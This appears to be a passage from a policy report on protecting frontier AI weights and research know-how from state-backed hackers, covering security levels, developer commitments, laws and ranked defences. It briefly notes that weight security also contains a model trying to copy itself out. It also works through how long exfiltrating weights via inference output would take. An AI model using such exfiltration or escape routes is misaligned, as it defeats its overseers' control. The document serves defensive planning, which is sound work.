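The bureaus' resources call for a higher security level than their known methods do. By RAND's definitions, a developer needs SL4 to stop an ordinary bureau operation. But most of the methods in the indictments call for measures that RAND lists at SL1 to SL3, such as quick software patching, security keys and checks on suppliers. SL3 would probably have prevented many of these break-ins, but it would be unlikely to stop a bureau that kept trying for years.

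### Separate levels for know-how

The 2024 scale covers only weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends it to what this report calls training know-how. The paper keeps the five classes of attack but gives weights and know-how separate security levels, labelled WSL and ISL. It also lists 44 ways to steal know-how. Six are new to the scale, including drawing secrets out of someone in conversation and reading a screen over an employee's shoulder.

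The main proposed remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with those who need it. At ISL3, the developer sets up formal compartments and monitors what passes between them. ISL4 adds networks with no outside connection and strict rules on foreign travel. ISL5 bans remote work and may require living quarters on site.

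A developer may choose different levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of WSL4 for weights and ISL2 for know-how, which would suit a developer that thinks thieves are mainly after its weights. The hacking cases suggest that the bureaus are more likely to take know-how, because their hackers have repeatedly stolen code and documents but have never publicly been caught stealing a frontier model. ISL2 is meant to stop a lone professional working for a few weeks, so it would leave know-how exposed to a bureau.

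### What developers promise

Anthropic has been unusually specific about which attackers it expects to stop. Its ASL-3 Security Standard applies to models it considers dangerous enough to need extra protection. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the standard covered criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and employees, but covered state-sponsored programmes only if they used broad, untargeted techniques. That might include Hafnium's mass break-ins to email servers, but it would exclude the Jiangsu bureau's pursuit of one engine.

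In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the standard further by excluding all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Until then it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new wording would have excluded an employee like the two the Jiangsu bureau recruited in Suzhou.

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as voluntary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, is organised around a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, and sets rules for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) discusses weight security as one of the measures for containing the company's own models. The same barriers could protect against both a thief and a model that tried to copy itself out.

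Other developers' frameworks from 2025 varied widely. xAI said its security could stop a motivated non-state attacker. Google DeepMind used RAND's scale and recommended SL4 for future models able to automate the work of its AI research teams. OpenAI listed types of control, such as threat modelling, access limits and independent audits. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. Companies revise these documents often, so a promise from 2025 may no longer apply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers had made no public security commitments.

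Developers may also do less than they promise. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker says that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own computers and laptops, but expects this to become rarer. A developer that allows this does not meet RAND's benchmark even for SL2.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or copying. Each company chooses its own level of protection. It must also report certain incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. A bureau could use a stolen model to look for software flaws without causing either, and the developer would then have no duty under this rule to report the theft.

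New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. A company that signs the code's safety and security chapter must state which attackers it aims to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. It must also report serious security breaches, including theft of weights, within days. European regulators are therefore more likely than California's officials to learn about a quiet theft.

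A separate RAND study looked at how governments enforce security standards in high-risk industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It identified four essentials: capable leadership, clear requirements, verification and enforcement. The American state laws are weakest on verification, because developers mostly describe their own security and neither state sets a minimum standard that an inspector could check.

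Official guidance has mostly dealt with related problems. In May 2025 American and allied agencies advised organisations to encrypt and digitally sign the data they use for AI, and to track where it came from. The American advisory of September 2026 concerned distillation. Several leading companies have also agreed with President Trump to police themselves, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, but the commitment is voluntary.

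### Defences that the documented cases support

The record most strongly supports tighter control over suppliers, because the Tianjin hackers and later groups reached so many victims through suppliers. A developer should know which outside companies can reach its systems, give each one a separate account, and cut off access that nobody uses. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is going further and replacing some outside software with its own. This leaves hackers fewer suppliers to exploit, but new software has its own flaws, and fewer outsiders will have looked for them.

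Fixing internet-facing systems quickly has nearly as much support. The Guangdong hackers mainly used published flaws, and many victims of the Exchange attacks were still exposed after Microsoft released a fix. Mathur reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, but it suggests that even a well-funded developer may still have a lot of ordinary repair work to do.

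Employees' personal accounts also need protection, because hackers have targeted the personal accounts of OpenAI's staff, American officials and officials' spouses. A developer can offer staff and their families security keys and help with suspicious messages. It should make this help voluntary, because monitoring private accounts would invade their privacy.

Thefts by insiders are good evidence for limiting who can copy code or weights, though the main AI case, Linwei Ding's, has no established link to a bureau. RAND's experts disagreed about how strict the limits should be. Some said that weights cannot be secure unless at most a few dozen people have access, and others thought such a drastic cut unnecessary or unworkable. Software that lets researchers use a model without copying its weights can make strict limits more workable.

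Limits on outgoing data have less direct support, because no public case involves a bureau copying a frontier model. But the bureaus' hackers have moved terabytes in total, and model weights are large enough that limiting transfer speed could matter. RAND's experts disagreed about this measure too, perhaps because the protection it gives depends on how busy the service is. Suppose a service sends its customers 100,000 tokens a second at about four bytes each, or 0.4 megabytes a second. A thief who managed to replace all of that output with pieces of the 1.05-terabyte model from the earlier example would need about 30 days to copy it. On a service 100 times as busy, the theft would take about seven hours.

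A limit on outbound data works best on machines that have little reason to send any, such as a training cluster. For busy services, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking the model's outputs for signs of hidden weights. The aim is to make secretly copying the weights take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

Finally, developers should keep logs for several years. Some intruders, such as UNC6508 and the Guangdong hackers, stayed for years or came back later. A developer that deletes its logs after 12 months may never learn how such intruders got in or what they took. It should also store copies that an intruder with a stolen administrator password cannot erase. The logs will contain a detailed history of employees' work, so the developer needs to restrict who can read them.

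The table ranks the defences by how strongly the public cases support them.

| Defence | Main evidence | Strength of evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict suppliers' access | Tianjin and Hubei cases; Silk Typhoon | Strong | Slower work with outside companies |
| Repair internet-facing systems quickly | Guangdong and Shanghai cases | Strong | Staff time, interruptions |
| Keep logs for years | Guangdong and Hubei cases; UNC6508 | Strong | Storage, employees' privacy |
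| Protect personal accounts | Hainan and Hubei cases; emails to OpenAI's staff | Moderate; few known results | Support for staff and families |
| Limit who can copy code and weights | Jiangsu case; Ding's thefts | Moderate; only the first involves a bureau | Slower research |
| Limit outgoing data | Large thefts of other files | Indirect | Delays to legitimate transfers |
| Lock weights inside protected hardware | No public case of a bureau's hackers attacking or defeating it | Forecast | Slower models, new equipment |
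| Keep weights and research at isolated sites | No public case of a bureau's hackers reaching one | Forecast | New buildings, severe limits on staff |

### Defences that rest on forecasts

Confidential computing is the best-known form of hardware protection. A chip checks that it is running approved software before it receives the key to encrypted weights. It then prevents other programs, including the cloud company's, from reading the weights. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step for weight security.

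Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that developers serve many customers from rented machines they do not physically control. Someone with access to the surrounding hardware could read weights as they move between chips, or straight from a chip's memory. Confidential computing blocks many of these routes, but it makes responses about 10 to 20 per cent slower, and most models run without it. Even with confidential computing, the weights are unencrypted in the chip's main memory, so someone able to probe the hardware might still recover them. *CloakLM* proposes scattering the weights around that memory as an extra obstacle.

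Researchers have demonstrated some of these attacks, but no public case shows a bureau's hackers using one or attacking an isolated site. A developer that spends heavily on defences against either kind of attack is preparing for what a bureau might do in the future.

Experts who favour these measures have good reason not to wait for a documented case, because the measures take years to build. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from frontier developers. The group wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch on protection against leading states within six months of deciding to.

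The bureaus could also use methods that nobody has seen them use. In 2024, RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights, and judged eight of them probably beyond attackers in OC1 to OC3 but feasible for those in OC4 or OC5. A company that prepared only for the methods in the indictments could overlook these.

Even if no defence can stop an OC5 operation, as some experts reasonably argue, one that only delays the theft can still be worth having. Chinese models lag the frontier by seven months on average, so delaying the theft of a publicly available model by that long would remove most of its value to the thief. A restricted model might stay valuable for longer.

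On balance, the documented cases justify adopting the first six defences in the table now. They do not by themselves justify the last two, but those take a long time to build, which is a good reason to start designing them, especially for models that a bureau's own hackers could use.

### What the measures cost

Anthropic has provided the clearest example of how much time tighter security can take. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company was tightening its safety and security before training its next generation of models. According to Mathur, it delayed the start of training by at least six weeks, from November to January, partly to protect its weights better. It is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, and has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its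 most sensitive models. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. He may extend it if progress is too slow, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

The six-week delay is about a fifth of the average Chinese lag, so Anthropic is giving up a modest part of its lead over Chinese companies. Its lead over American competitors may be only a few months, so the delay could use up a larger share of it. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, the company warned investors in a share prospectus filed in October that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

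Tech Trenches also objects that outsiders cannot check the delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date and only it will decide when its security is good enough. The blog accepts that the company probably postponed something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But a postponement does not show that the weights are safer. Outside testers would have to try to steal them to find that out.

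Protecting know-how would change researchers' daily lives more than protecting weights does. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' ISL4 includes publication reviews, social media rules, and a duty to report certain relationships. Their ISL5 bars anyone from working across the most sensitive compartments, although AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. These rules would also make it harder for outside scientists to check a developer's claims, and could drive away some of the people whose knowledge the developer wants to protect.

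### Whether companies can manage alone

Many security specialists think that private companies cannot withstand a leading state without government help. RAND thought in 2024 that reaching SL5 would probably require help from the national security community. The Institute for Progress (IFP) has published a proposal by people who helped devise the SL scale for a national effort to reach SL5.

The argument for government help is strongest where governments have something that companies cannot buy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers lack governments' access to classified intelligence about threats. A warning that a bureau was preparing to attack a particular supplier could protect a developer better than another layer of security software. Governments can also vet staff more thoroughly and threaten a foreign state with consequences.

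For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 specialists to rank possible projects. The specialists ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage first for importance, better sharing of information about threats and incidents second, and partnerships between government and AI companies sixth. For cost-effectiveness, they put three more modest projects at the top: a library of security guidance, specifications for testing defences, and plans for responding to incidents. Some of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and the paper discloses that the company could profit from the recommendations.

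One reply is that companies can do most of the urgent work themselves. They don't need clearance to restrict a supplier's account, repair a server or keep logs, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think even ISL3 is probably achievable within a recognisable company structure. Government involvement also doesn't guarantee safety. Hackers linked to the bureaus have allegedly broken into NASA and the US Treasury, and RAND lists several American intelligence agencies among organisations that suffered severe breaches despite spending heavily on security.

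The reply is convincing for the defences that the documented cases support. A developer has no reason to postpone those while it waits for help. The reply is less convincing for SL4 and SL5. A company can pay for an isolated building, but without intelligence about the attackers it would have to guess which of its staff, suppliers and machines a bureau had already compromised.
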